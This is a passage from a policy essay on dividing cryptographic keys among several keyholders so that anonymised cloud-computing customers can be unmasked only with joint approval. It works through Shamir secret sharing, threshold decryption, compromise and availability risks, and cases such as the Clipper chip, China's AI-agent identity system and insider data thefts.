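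For cloud customers, the weak point is the names office. It holds a readable list of every large customer and learns whom each request concerns. That list is sensitive even without the codes, and anyone who obtains both offices' lists can match all 200 companies at once. The offices also have to keep dates off their lists, because a company that joined on the day C-117 first appeared is easy to match. Both offices must take part in every unmasking, so if a fire destroys either one's list, all unmasking stops until the providers supply that list again.

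### Dividing the key

A key is a very long number. Dividing its digits among five keyholders would be a bad way to share it, because any four of them together would have only a fifth of the digits left to guess.

Random numbers hide the key properly. The examples here use only the numbers 0 to 16 and replace any other result with its remainder after division by 17 (working modulo 17). Suppose the key is 11. Whoever divides it picks two shares at random, say 5 and 9, and makes the third 14, because 5 + 9 + 14 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 11. Any two shares are equally consistent with every possible key. Crypto-Book's servers likewise each supply one part of a user's key, so the key stays secret as long as at least one server is honest. But if any keyholder loses its share, no one can recover the key.

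*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key so that only some of the shares are needed to use it. It starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Even a 3-of-5 arrangement, in which any three of five keyholders can open the cabinet, takes ten padlocks and six keys each.

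Shamir replaced the padlocks with a curve. Two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola, the curve of an equation with an x² in it. He made the secret the height of the curve at x = 0 and gave each keyholder a different point on it. For a 3-of-5 split of the key 11, the dealer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and uses the curve 11 + 3x + 5x²:

| Keyholder (x) | 11 + 3x + 5x² | Share (modulo 17) |
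|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 37 | 3 |
| 3 | 65 | 14 |
| 4 | 103 | 1 |
| 5 | 151 | 15 |

Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 recover the key by multiplying their shares by the weights 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results:

3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 1 × 14 = 11

The weights depend only on which keyholders take part. When keyholders 1, 2 and 3 do, keyholder 1's weight is (0 − 2)(0 − 3) divided by (1 − 2)(1 − 3), or 6 ÷ 2 = 3. Another trio gets the same key with different weights. For keyholders 1, 4 and 5, the weights are 13, 4 and 1, and the sum is 26 + 4 + 15 = 45, which again leaves a remainder of 11.

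Now suppose that only keyholders 1 and 2 pool their shares. They know that the key is 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + s, or s − 3, where s is keyholder 3's share. If s is 14, the key is 11, and if s is 3, the key is 0. Each of the 17 possible values of s gives a different key, and because the dealer picked the curve at random, all 17 are equally likely. The pair therefore know no more about the key than someone with no shares, and a faster computer wouldn't help them. A real scheme would replace 17 with a prime number nearly 80 digits long, so guessing would be hopeless.

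### Opening one record without rebuilding the key

Shamir imagined a company whose cheque-signing machine rebuilds the signing key from any three executives' cards and destroys it moments later. A cloud scheme that worked this way would require trusting whoever ran the machine, because a copy of the rebuilt key would open all 200 customers' records.

*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how keyholders can use a split key without reassembling it. In threshold cryptography, each keyholder does part of the calculation with its own share, and only the partial results are combined.

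Many public-key systems rely on powers of a number, which are easy to calculate but very hard to undo when the numbers are full size. The toy key uses powers of 8, keeping only the remainder after division by 103. These remainders repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-17 arithmetic as the shares. The private key is 11, and the public key is the remainder for 8¹¹, which is 23.

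1. To seal Larkspur's record, the provider picks a random number, say 3. It calculates 23³, which comes to 13, and uses 13 to lock the name. It attaches 8³, which comes to 100, to the record and discards the 3.
2. Someone with the whole private key could calculate 100¹¹, which also comes to 13, and open the record.
3. Instead, keyholders 1, 2 and 3 raise 100 to the power of their own shares, 2, 3 and 14. They send the results, 9, 76 and 61, to the official entitled to the name.
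4. The official combines these using the same weights as before, now as powers: 9³ × 76⁻³ × 61 comes to 13, which opens the record.

The number 13 opens only this record, because the provider picks a new random number for each record. So after five approved unmaskings, the other 195 customers' records are as well protected as before. The keyholders don't see each other's shares and, unlike the names office in a record split, don't need to learn the customer's name.

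With numbers this small, anyone could work back from 9 to the share 2 by trying every power. Nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer with the full-size numbers used in practice, but a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one without stealing any shares. A scheme whose records must stay sealed for many years would need encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

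*VeilAudit* (Qiao, Dong and Gondal, 2025) proposes joint decryption for users of blockchains, which are shared transaction ledgers. It adds an audit key that shows whether two records belong to the same user without naming anyone. A cloud regulator could use such a key to learn whether C-117 and D-042 are the same company. Like the stockbrokers' codes, the scheme would need protection against someone testing the names of likely companies.

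### Creating, checking and renewing the shares

If one machine generates the key and distributes the shares, whoever runs that machine briefly holds the whole key and can keep a copy.

Distributed key generation avoids this. Each of the five keyholders picks its own secret number, draws a random curve that starts from it, and sends every other keyholder one point on that curve. Each then adds the points it has received to its own to get its share. The key is the sum of the five secret numbers, which nobody ever adds up. If they were 4, 9, 2, 16 and 14, the total would be 45, or 11 modulo 17. The keyholders can still calculate the public key, because each publishes 8 raised to the power of its secret number, and multiplying these together gives 23.

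In Torben Pedersen's early, simple version of this protocol, a dishonest participant who waits to see what the others publish can skew the resulting key. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, showed that Pedersen's version is still secure enough for some uses, including one kind of digital signature. The designers of a cloud scheme would have to establish whether it is secure enough for theirs.

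A dishonest or faulty keyholder can also spoil an unmasking. If keyholder 2 sends 75 instead of 76, the official gets the wrong number, can't open the record, and can't tell who was at fault. Verifiable secret sharing addresses this by publishing disguised values that keyholders can check their shares against. Keyholders can also attach a mathematical proof that they used their shares correctly. The official can then reject the bad contribution, record who sent it, and ask keyholder 4 instead.

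Shares can also leak one at a time over several years. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, proposed renewing them at regular intervals without changing the key, an idea that Shamir had mentioned briefly. In the toy scheme, the keyholders could jointly add 4x + x² to the old curve. This is zero at x = 0, so the key is still 11, but every share changes:

| Keyholder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
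|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old share | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| New share | 7 | 15 | 1 | 16 | 9 |

A thief who stole the first two old shares and later steals keyholder 3's new one calculates 3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 1 = −2, or 15 modulo 17, which is the wrong key. The public key stays the same, so the providers don't have to reseal anything.

Renewal only works if the keyholders delete their old shares, including any in backups, because three shares from the same period are enough to use the key, however old they are. It also doesn't stop an intruder who is still inside a keyholder's system from reading the new share. But it does make it easier to change the membership. The keyholders can issue shares to a replacement or change the threshold, and the departing member's old share is then useless on its own.

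These techniques are decades old, but official US standards for them are still some way off. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited developers to submit designs for public study. NIST lists 60 preliminary entries from three rounds that ended in October 2026. About two-thirds involve signatures, and only seven list public-key encryption, the category that unmasking needs. Developers must discuss how their designs would recover from an attacker who breaks into one keyholder after another, but they don't have to implement this. A government buying such a system should therefore ask for share renewal explicitly.

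### How many keyholders, and how many must agree

A higher threshold makes the key harder to steal and harder to use. Suppose each keyholder has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing control of its share, whether to a hacker, a corrupt employee or an improper order, and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when a request arrives. Suppose also that what happens to one keyholder doesn't affect the others.

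There are ten ways to choose three keyholders out of five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 per cent. Adding the small chances of four or five brings it to 0.116 per cent. The same method gives the other figures:

| Arrangement | Enough shares compromised to use the key | Too few keyholders available |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
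| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.09% |

With five requests a year, a 3-of-5 scheme would have too few keyholders available about once in 23 years, while a 5-of-5 scheme would have too few about twice a year. Most of these shortages would only delay a request, but in a 5-of-5 scheme the permanent loss of one share also destroys the key.

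Shamir suggested making the number of shares one less than twice the threshold, as in 2-of-3, 3-of-5 and 5-of-9. If a fire destroys two shares of a 3-of-5 key and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the keyholders can still use the key with the three shares they have, but the thief is one share short.

A keyholder that refuses to take part has the same effect as one whose device is broken. Three refusals block an unmasking in a 3-of-5 scheme, and two block it in a 4-of-5 scheme. In a 5-of-5 scheme, any keyholder can block every request. Shamir warned that giving each member a veto could paralyse a group.

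Some keyholders can have more power than others. In Shamir's example, a company's president has three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. If a cloud statute required a court's participation every time, the court could hold three shares and four other bodies one each, with a threshold of five. The court could then use the key with any two of the others, but those four could not use it without the court. On the same assumptions, the risk of compromise would be about 0.07 per cent, lower than for 3-of-5. But the scheme would be unable to act about 10 per cent of the time, mostly because the court would be unavailable.

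### When one cause reaches every keyholder

These figures hold only if the keyholders fail independently. A single cause, such as a flaw in software they share or an order from one government, could compromise all five in the same year. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, the risk for the 3-of-5 key rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1 per cent, nearly ten times what it was.

Adding keyholders barely reduces the total risk. Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 cuts the independent part by a factor of about 35, but the total falls only from 1.11 to 1.00 per cent. Halving the chance of the shared cause would bring the total down to about 0.6 per cent without adding anyone. Renewing the shares every three months would cut the independent part from 0.12 to about 0.008 per cent a year if each renewal also expelled any intruders, but it wouldn't stop an attack that reached all five keyholders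 at once.

Independence therefore matters more than the number of keyholders. As Brandão and colleagues point out, the threshold alone doesn't show how hard it is to compromise that many keyholders. If they all use the same operating system, an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to break into every one with almost no extra effort. Brandão and colleagues suggest varying the operating system, supplier and location, among other things. Whoever runs a cloud scheme should also check where the keyholders' own computers are. If all five rent servers from the same cloud provider, a break-in there could expose every share.

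Five different systems need five sets of security reviews, and a small body may run its system badly. If each of five keyholders had a 20 per cent chance of being compromised, a 3-of-5 key would have a 5.8 per cent chance of being compromised, slightly worse than a single custodian at 5 per cent. The 1 per cent figure for a shared cause is also an assumption. Nobody can confidently measure the chance of an undiscovered software flaw or a future government's order, yet it accounts for most of the risk in these examples.

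### Agreement without good reasons

Splitting the key can ensure that a set number of keyholders must agree, but not that they have a good reason. If three of them approve a request for C-117 without reading it, their shares will still open the record. If approvals were as routine as those the intelligence briefers got, requiring three would be little better than requiring one.

If each keyholder's device required a judge's signed order, the quality of the decision would depend on the judge. If the keyholders judged the reasons themselves, each would need the evidence and enough time to study it. Even then, each might assume the others had studied it more carefully.

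Three keyholders acting in bad faith could also pool their shares on a separate computer, rebuild the whole key and open all 200 records without leaving a log entry.

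## Split custody in practice, and who should hold the shares

Whether three keyholders would secretly pool their shares depends on who they are. Splitting a key works best when the keyholders have different employers, are subject to different laws and have different reasons to refuse.

The case for split custody is that it can work even with keyholders who would be poor sole custodians, provided that too few of them fail at once to open a record. If the agency's director orders his staff to open Larkspur's record, they can supply only one share. A corrupt clerk at the court can also supply only one.

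Splitting the key also lets people who distrust each other accept the same scheme, because they don't have to agree on which keyholders are honest. A cloud company that would never trust the Commerce Department with the key might accept an arrangement in which the Department needs help from a court office and a privacy body to use it. A Commerce official who would never leave the key with cloud companies might accept it too.

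### Clipper's two halves

In April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let investigators with a wiretap order listen in. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret key. The government divided that key into two random-looking numbers, and nobody could reconstruct it without both. In February 1994 the Attorney General named NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division as the two holders.

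To decrypt a call, investigators would read the chip's serial number from data the chip sent with the call, then ask both holders for their shares of its key. The government's procedures required investigators to certify that they had legal authority, but not to show the holders the court order, so the holders would mostly have been checking that a form was complete. A defendant could not get evidence excluded because officials had broken those procedures.

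They also both answered to the president, who could dismiss the secretaries of Commerce and the Treasury and so could have instructed both to release a key. Critics wanted at least one half held outside the executive branch, by the courts or a private organisation. A court office would not have taken orders from the president, but it would have helped with wiretaps that its own judges might later have to rule on. A private holder would have been further from the government but easier to buy or bankrupt. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that a future system should allow private holders, and the administration's later proposals did. By 1996 the administration had moved on from the chip, which few people outside the government had bought.

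Clipper therefore never really tested whether its holders would refuse an improper request. Its design is still a useful warning, because splitting a key gives little protection if one person can give orders to every keyholder. The design also released too much, since investigators with both numbers could decrypt every call from that telephone, including any they had recorded before the order. Threshold decryption would avoid this by opening one record at a time.

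Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already proposed a better arrangement in 1992. Users would divide their own keys among several trustees, and each trustee could check that its piece was genuine without learning the key. Micali wanted trustees with different loyalties, so that nobody could easily win over enough of them to recover a key. He also saw that a trustee might warn the person under investigation, and described how trustees could hand over their pieces without knowing whose key they were helping to recover. Cloud schemes would face the same tension, because a keyholder that sympathises with customers is less likely to conspire against them but more likely to warn a customer under investigation.

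### China's names and links

China has built a system that divides records instead of a key. It covers AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people, often by dealing with other companies' software. As He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe it, an agent can prove that a verified person stands behind it without revealing who that is:

1. The person proves their identity, with a face scan, to the online identity service of the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police.
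2. The service sends the State Information Center, a body under the national planning commission, a reference number and confirmation that the person is real. It does not send the name.
3. The Center records which agents belong to that number and gives each agent a credential to show to the services it uses.
4. To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the Center to surrender the reference number, then compels the ministry's service to turn the number into a name.

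Only the legal authority learns both the name and the agent. The ministry, like the names office in a record split, never sees the agent, and the Center, like the codes office, never sees the name.

The system would check an organisation such as Larkspur against the market regulator's business register, not the police ministry's service. He and colleagues say little about how organisations are checked, partly because they regard a company's identity as largely public. But a cloud scheme still has to hide the fact that Larkspur is C-117, even if anyone can look Larkspur up.

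The paper is frank about the system's limits, considering that its authors include staff of the institutions that run it and the founder of a company with a stake in the operating venture. They concede that the Chinese state can lawfully compel both agencies and that nothing technical would stop the agencies from answering an improper request. Only law and policy require each agency to insist on a valid legal instrument, and the system never notifies the person traced.

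The split seems even weaker when the police do the tracing. Law enforcement bodies are among the authorities that may trace an agent, and the police ministry already has the names, so the police would need outside help only from the State Information Center. One trace could also expose a person's other agents, because they all share one reference number and the Center can list them.

Two human rights groups, CHRD and ARTICLE 19, had already warned in *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the draft rules for the ministry's identity service would restrict free expression and hinder the work of human rights defenders. Their concern matters for custody because this service keeps half of the tracing records.

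He and colleagues expected a public launch between July and September 2026, but there seem to be no public reports that it happened. Another agent-identity network began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, after an earlier one in Beijing. That network belongs to a different body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to 新华网's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026), a Chinese news report. So there is no public record yet of traces granted or refused under the two-agency split.

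#### Agencies or key shares

He and colleagues also offer a way to choose between their design and two alternatives. In a user-held system, such as the European Union's digital identity wallet, people decide what to reveal. In state escrow, as in China, public bodies hold the identity and release it through legal process. The third option is a threshold system.

Their main test is whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. They favour state escrow if companies are the greater danger, because companies never get the names, and user-held credentials if the state is. The legal stakes can change the answer, and they advise against escrow altogether if courts can't restrain the authority that does the tracing. They don't say whether China's courts can.

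A user-held system would not help unmask cloud customers, because a front for a sanctioned company would decline to identify itself. The remaining options are to have agencies hold the key or to split it into shares. He and colleagues accept that a threshold system resists abuse better than theirs. They say they did not build one because it would have meant re-engineering the national identity service. They also object more generally that many institutions would have to manage keys, that missing keyholders could delay a legitimate trace, and that the state would in practice appoint the keyholders anyway.

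The first two objections are much weaker for 200 cloud customers and five requests a year than for a whole country's AI agents. The third applies in full unless some keyholders come from outside the government. He and colleagues are also right that compelling two agencies leaves paperwork in both, while keyholders who pool copied shares may leave none. A cloud scheme could also require that paperwork, but the paperwork would record only openings made through the proper channel.

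### A consortium that votes

An anonymity network passes a person's internet traffic through several relays, often volunteers' computers, so that websites can't see where it came from. The best known is Tor. *Seldom* (Wagner, Matzutt and Henze, 2026) presents the design and a prototype of a network that works like Tor but keeps a sealed record of each user's internet address. Only a consortium acting together can open the record.

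They would draw the consortium from the courts of participating governments, well-known privacy advocates, and companies with a history of resisting government demands for data, such as Apple and Mozilla. An unmasking would go like this:

1. The police notice suspicious traffic leaving the network and find the matching connection record.
2. They file a request with reasons on the consortium's ledger. The public sees at once that someone has made a request, but not whom it concerns.
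3. The members vote, and the ledger records how each one voted.
4. If the request passes, the last relay that carried the traffic checks proof of the vote, then reveals which sealed record belongs to the connection.
5. The members jointly remove the record's outer layers of encryption. They send their contributions to the last layer only to the police, so no member learns the address.
6. After a fixed delay, the reasons and the votes become public. Extending the delay takes a unanimous decision, so a single member can insist on publication.

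Step 4 needs the relay, which is outside the consortium, so the members can't easily leave an unmasking out of the public count. A cloud provider could fill the same role by keeping the link between C-117 and its sealed record, but it would then learn that the government was interested in Larkspur.

Wagner and colleagues also require more members to decrypt a record than to approve a request. Suppose a consortium of five approves requests with three votes but needs four shares to decrypt. Anyone who wanted to open a record without a vote would have to recruit four members instead of three. But after a three-to-two vote to approve a request, at least one of the members who voted no has to help decrypt the record. Wagner and colleagues assume that the losing side will cooperate. If both members refuse, the record stays shut, so approval in effect takes four votes.

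A cloud scheme could avoid relying on the losers by having a judge decide each request and letting the keyholders refuse only defective orders. Privacy advocates would then lose the power, which Wagner and colleagues value, to block even a legal request, such as one to unmask a whistleblower. The lawyer who opposes the agency in court would have to argue against such requests instead.

With 75 members taking part, the prototype took 32.8 seconds to unmask a user. That figure excludes network delays and assumes instant decisions, but Wagner and colleagues expect the human decisions to take hours or days. Designers of a cloud scheme with five keyholders should therefore focus more on when the keyholders are available than on computing time.

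Split custody depends on most of the consortium being honest. Wagner and colleagues argue that plotters would have to approach publicly known organisations in several countries, and that some of these would expose the plot. They expect honest members to delete their shares when old records expire, or sooner if a hostile government is about to take over. They don't specify the consortium's size or voting rule. Their last defence is that Seldom's users can go back to Tor if the consortium misbehaves. This would not protect cloud customers, because Larkspur can't opt out of a reporting duty.

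One of their safeguards would also work well for cloud providers. The network's administrators would regularly send dummy traffic and ask the consortium to unmask it, without telling the relay that the request was a test. An auditor could test a cloud provider by renting chips through a company created for the purpose and having the keyholders open that company's record. If this revealed the wrong name, the auditor would know that the provider had sealed the record incorrectly. Renting 500 chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour would cost $24,000.

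### Blocking a car without naming its owner

Some problems can be solved without learning anyone's name. US carmakers and the Department of Transportation developed a certificate system for radios that let cars warn each other of danger. A car broadcasts its position and speed about ten times a second and signs each message with a certificate. It changes certificates often so that nobody can track it by radio. But if it starts sending false warnings, other cars need to recognise all its certificates so they can ignore its messages.

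The system divides the information that links those certificates among several organisations:

| Organisation | What it knows or supplies |
|---|---|
| Registration authority | The car's long-term credential, but not the contents of its certificates |
| Certificate authority | The contents of the certificates, but not which car gets them |
| Two linkage authorities | One part each of a value that appears in every certificate |

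A faulty car can be blocked without anyone looking up its owner. Another body collects what it needs from each of the others and publishes two numbers. Other cars can use these to recognise the faulty car's certificates from then on, but not the ones it used before.

A cloud scheme could copy this one-way linking. Providers would give Larkspur a new code every month, and a judge could release the data that connects its future codes without exposing the reports already on file. But monthly codes would hide the trends that the regulator wants to see, and that loss probably outweighs the benefit.

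The idea of acting against a code would be easier to copy. A judge could order a provider to suspend C-117 without anyone unmasking the customer. In the Chinese system, the State Information Center can similarly cut off all of a person's agents without learning the person's name. The rules on who may request this and how the person can appeal are still unsettled, as He and colleagues admit. A cloud statute would need to settle both, because losing 4,000 chips in the middle of a training run hurts a company whether or not the regulator knows its name.

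The comparison with cars has limits. The system has seen only modest use on the road, and its main purpose is to ignore bad messages, not to investigate anyone. The system also depends on the organisations actually being separate. If one company ran both linkage authorities, a single break-in or court order could expose both parts of the value.

### The election that nobody could count

In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, held an online election for its officers and directors. Decrypting the result required key shares from all three trustees. One trustee permanently lost their share, so nobody could count the votes and the association had to hold the election again. It replaced the trustee and changed the rule so that any two of the three could decrypt the result.

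The rule that every trustee had to take part failed because of one honest mistake. If cryptographers can lose a share, so can a court office or a trade association. A cloud scheme would recover more easily than an election, because providers could reseal the records. But until they did, nobody could be unmasked through the scheme, and a keyholder could obstruct an inquiry by deliberately "losing" its share.

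### Five possible keyholders

For cloud computing, the obvious candidates to hold shares of the key are the regulating agency, a court office, a privacy body, an association of cloud providers and a foreign partner. If a judge has already approved the request, each keyholder only has to check the order and use its share.

The agency would be the quickest and probably the best equipped. But it also makes the request, so its share would not check its own conduct. If any three of five keyholders can open a record and the agency is one of them, it needs to persuade only two others.

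A court office would be independent of the agency, but it should also be separate from the judge who signs the orders and keep its share on a different system from the judge's signing key. Otherwise, one break-in at the courthouse would give an attacker both a valid-looking order and a share.

A privacy body, such as a data protection authority, exists to object to this kind of intrusion, so it is the public body most likely to read an order carefully. But it may be small and short of engineers, and in some countries the government can dismiss its leaders.

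Cloud providers have good engineers and a commercial reason to protect their customers, but their association is the candidate most likely to leak. It would never see the name Larkspur, but it would see the code C-117 and could alert the provider that issued it with one call. Leaving the code out of the request wouldn't solve this, because the provider could recognise the number it attached to the record when sealing it. The agency could disguise that number mathematically before sending it, but the association couldn't then check that it was helping to open the record the judge had named.

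A foreign partner, perhaps the Dutch regulator, is the only candidate that an American order can't easily compel. It is also likely to be the slowest, and it might withhold its share during an unrelated trade dispute. The Netherlands would presumably want the United States to hold a share of the Dutch key in return, which would give each government some reason not to misuse its share.

Qiao and colleagues suggest a smaller group for unmasking blockchain users: a court, a regulator and a body that represents the project's community. A cloud version might replace the community body with the provider association. If all three had to agree, the association could block any request, including requests about its own members' customers. If any two were enough, the regulator could unmask a customer with only the court's agreement.

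### Comparing the line-ups

Suppose the agency takes 1 hour to respond, the court office 4, the privacy body 8, the provider association 24 and the foreign partner 48. Suppose also that an independent custodian is added, and that it takes 2 hours because it has few other duties. These times are invented, but the order seems plausible. If every keyholder gets the request at once, a scheme that needs three shares takes only as long as the third-fastest reply.

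| Keyholders | Shares needed | Who could block | Whose help the agency would need to open records secretly | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, court office | Both | Either one | The court office | 4 hours |
| Agency, court office, privacy body | Any 2 | Any two | One other | 4 hours |
| Agency, court office, privacy body, provider association, foreign partner | Any 3 | Any three | Two others | 8 hours |
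| The same five | Any 4 | Any two | Three others | 24 hours |
| Custodian, court office, privacy body, provider association, foreign partner | Any 3 | Any three | Three | 8 hours |

The last two rows protect customers from the agency equally well, because it would need three accomplices in either case. But replacing the agency with a custodian lets requests go through three times as fast as raising the threshold to four, and blocking one takes three refusals instead of two. The agency doesn't need a share, since it can still ask for names and receive them. The main drawback is that the custodian would need its own staff and premises. If the agency were removed but not replaced, a request that needed three of the remaining four keyholders would take 24 hours, and any two of them could block it.

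Even with the line-up in the last row, the custodian, the court office and the privacy body could open a record by themselves, and all three could be public bodies in one country. To make sure that someone outside the government takes part, the scheme could require shares from two of those three bodies and from either the provider association or the foreign partner. This is easy to arrange by splitting the key into two parts that add up to it. The three public bodies would share one part so that any two of them could use it, and the two outsiders would each hold a copy of the other part.

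With the same 5 per cent risk of compromise and 10 per cent risk of unavailability as before, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Any 3 of 5 | Two public bodies and one outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that enough shares are compromised in a year | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| Chance that too few keyholders are available for a request | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Time, using the invented figures | 8 hours | 24 hours |

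At five requests a year, the second arrangement would fail to answer on time about once in five years, far more often than the first. It protects against theft only slightly better. Its main benefit is that the public bodies can't open a record without an outsider knowing.

Twenty-four hours is too slow when a hijacked account is about to disappear. Paying every keyholder to have someone on call at night would be safer than letting the custodian and the court office open records alone in an emergency. The key can't be made to work only in real emergencies, so anyone who obtained those two shares could open every record at any time. If the provider association could answer within four hours, the slower arrangement would also take four hours.

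The provider association would then take part in nearly every unmasking, because it would usually answer before the foreign partner. That is a poor result, because the association is the keyholder most likely to warn a customer. A university or a civil liberties group would make a better outsider, since it would have no cloud customers to protect. The scheme would have to pay for its equipment and on-call staff, from a fund that the agency doesn't control. The foreign partner could remain as a backup for when the first outsider is unavailable or has lost its share. With that change, requiring an outsider seems worth the extra delays.

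## Where they part: insider abuse and political control

An outsider with a share of the key guards against both insider abuse and capture. In insider abuse, someone with authorised access breaks the rules and hides it from colleagues. In capture, the people who run the custodian order misuse of the key or go along with it.

### What insiders have taken

| Organisation | What insiders took | What exposed them | How long that took |
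|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Contact details from more than 6,000 accounts, including those of Saudi dissidents | A warning from intelligence officials | About a year |
| Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange | Names, addresses, identity documents and balances of 69,461 customers | A ransom demand | Four and a half months |
| FinCEN | Suspicious activity reports and other confidential files | News articles based on them | A year, to the arrest |
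| US tax agency | Tax data on about 405,000 taxpayers, most of them businesses | News articles based on them | About four years, to the criminal charge |

The Twitter case is the closest parallel to unmasking a cloud customer. In December 2014 Ahmad Abouammo, who managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, looked up the contact details behind an anonymous account that criticised the Saudi royal family. A Saudi official gave him payments and gifts worth about $240,000. The next year Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who had no need for users' details, went through thousands of accounts in six months. He left for Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him. A US jury convicted Abouammo in 2022.

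Starting in December 2024, criminals bribed Coinbase support contractors outside the United States. Coinbase caught some of the contractors through its monitoring and dismissed them, but it recognised that the cases were part of a single campaign only when the criminals demanded $20 million in May 2025.

The two government leakers gave their material to journalists. Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at FinCEN, passed bank reports to BuzzFeed News starting in October 2017 and described herself as a whistleblower. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the IRS, took President Trump's tax records and later those of thousands of wealthy people. He used broad searches to hide what he was looking for and moved the files through a private website to avoid the agency's checks on large downloads.

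All four organisations let one person read the information without asking anyone. None uncovered the full extent of a theft through its own monitoring, although cases that monitoring stops early seldom make the news. The greatest threat to a cloud scheme is a small theft, which is harder to detect than the large ones. Six thousand lookups should stand out in a log, but Larkspur's enemies need only one name, which an insider can memorise.

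Suppose one employee in a thousand would sell a customer's name in a given year. If 500 people at a provider can look up customers, the chance that at least one of them sells is 39 per cent. With 50 people at an agency it is about 5 per cent, and with ten at an independent custodian it is 1 per cent. If the custodian's device needs two of those ten people, the chance that two are corrupt is about 0.0045 per cent, or one in 22,000. But if a manager can order two subordinates to comply, the risk is at least 0.1 per cent, the chance that the manager is corrupt.

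These rates are invented, and bribers would target the few people with access. But the rates suggest that the number of people who can act alone matters more than which institution employs them. No choice of custodian removes the provider's 39 per cent, because its staff know the customers anyway. A court would probably give few people access. None of the four cases involved a court, but this is only weak evidence that courts are safe, since they hold fewer registers worth a bribe. A split key protects best against insiders, because a briber has to corrupt people at several organisations.

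### Who can dismiss the custodian

The usual protection against capture is to stop political leaders from dismissing the person in charge. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) has made that much harder.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute let the president remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court held six to three that the protection was unconstitutional. It overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had allowed such protections.

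Chief Justice Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power must answer to him, so that voters know whom to blame. He also thought that agencies shielded from the president tend to become subservient to Congress. Justice Sotomayor, in a dissent that Ballotpedia quotes, replied that the Constitution's text and history, long practice and the Court's precedents let Congress limit the causes for removal. Roberts's concern about accountability is valid for unmasking, because a custodian who answers to nobody could abuse the key too. But a president with the power to dismiss the custodian at will could use it to punish a refusal to carry out an improper request.

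The ruling probably reaches other commissions that sue in federal court, issue binding rules and decide claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. A key custodian would do none of these things. The Court did not decide whether the ruling covers bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature", or the Federal Reserve. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) explains that on the same day the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor for cause, on the narrow ground that she had not had a chance to argue her case.

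The ruling may cover even a custodian that only checks signatures, because the Court relied on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 decision that upheld the president's removal of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon, whose work was routine. So Congress can probably give the head of a custodian inside the executive branch a seven-year term, but may be unable to stop the president from ending it early.

When the Court strikes down a removal protection, it usually leaves the rest of the statute in force, so a custodian could lose its independence but keep its share of the key. The statute should provide that, if a court cancels the protection, the custodian's share passes to a named body outside the executive branch. A court office or a university would be a better choice than another agency. Congress could also give the whole key to non-government bodies, but it would then have to write their duties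 into contracts or licences that the executive doesn't administer.

The regulating agency is the candidate most exposed to political control, since the president directs it openly. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. The White House can properly shape a rule, and a rule is not a decision about one customer. Still, an agency that by its own account did not write the most important recent rule in its field would find it hard to refuse if the same people asked for a customer's name.

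### A watchdog without a quorum

A government can also disable an oversight body without taking it over. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews whether US counter-terrorism programmes respect people's rights. Its five members come from both parties and serve six-year terms. On 21 January 2025 two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails asking them to resign within two days, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). When they did not resign, the White House dismissed them. Their removal and the chair's departure left the board with one member, a Republican. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

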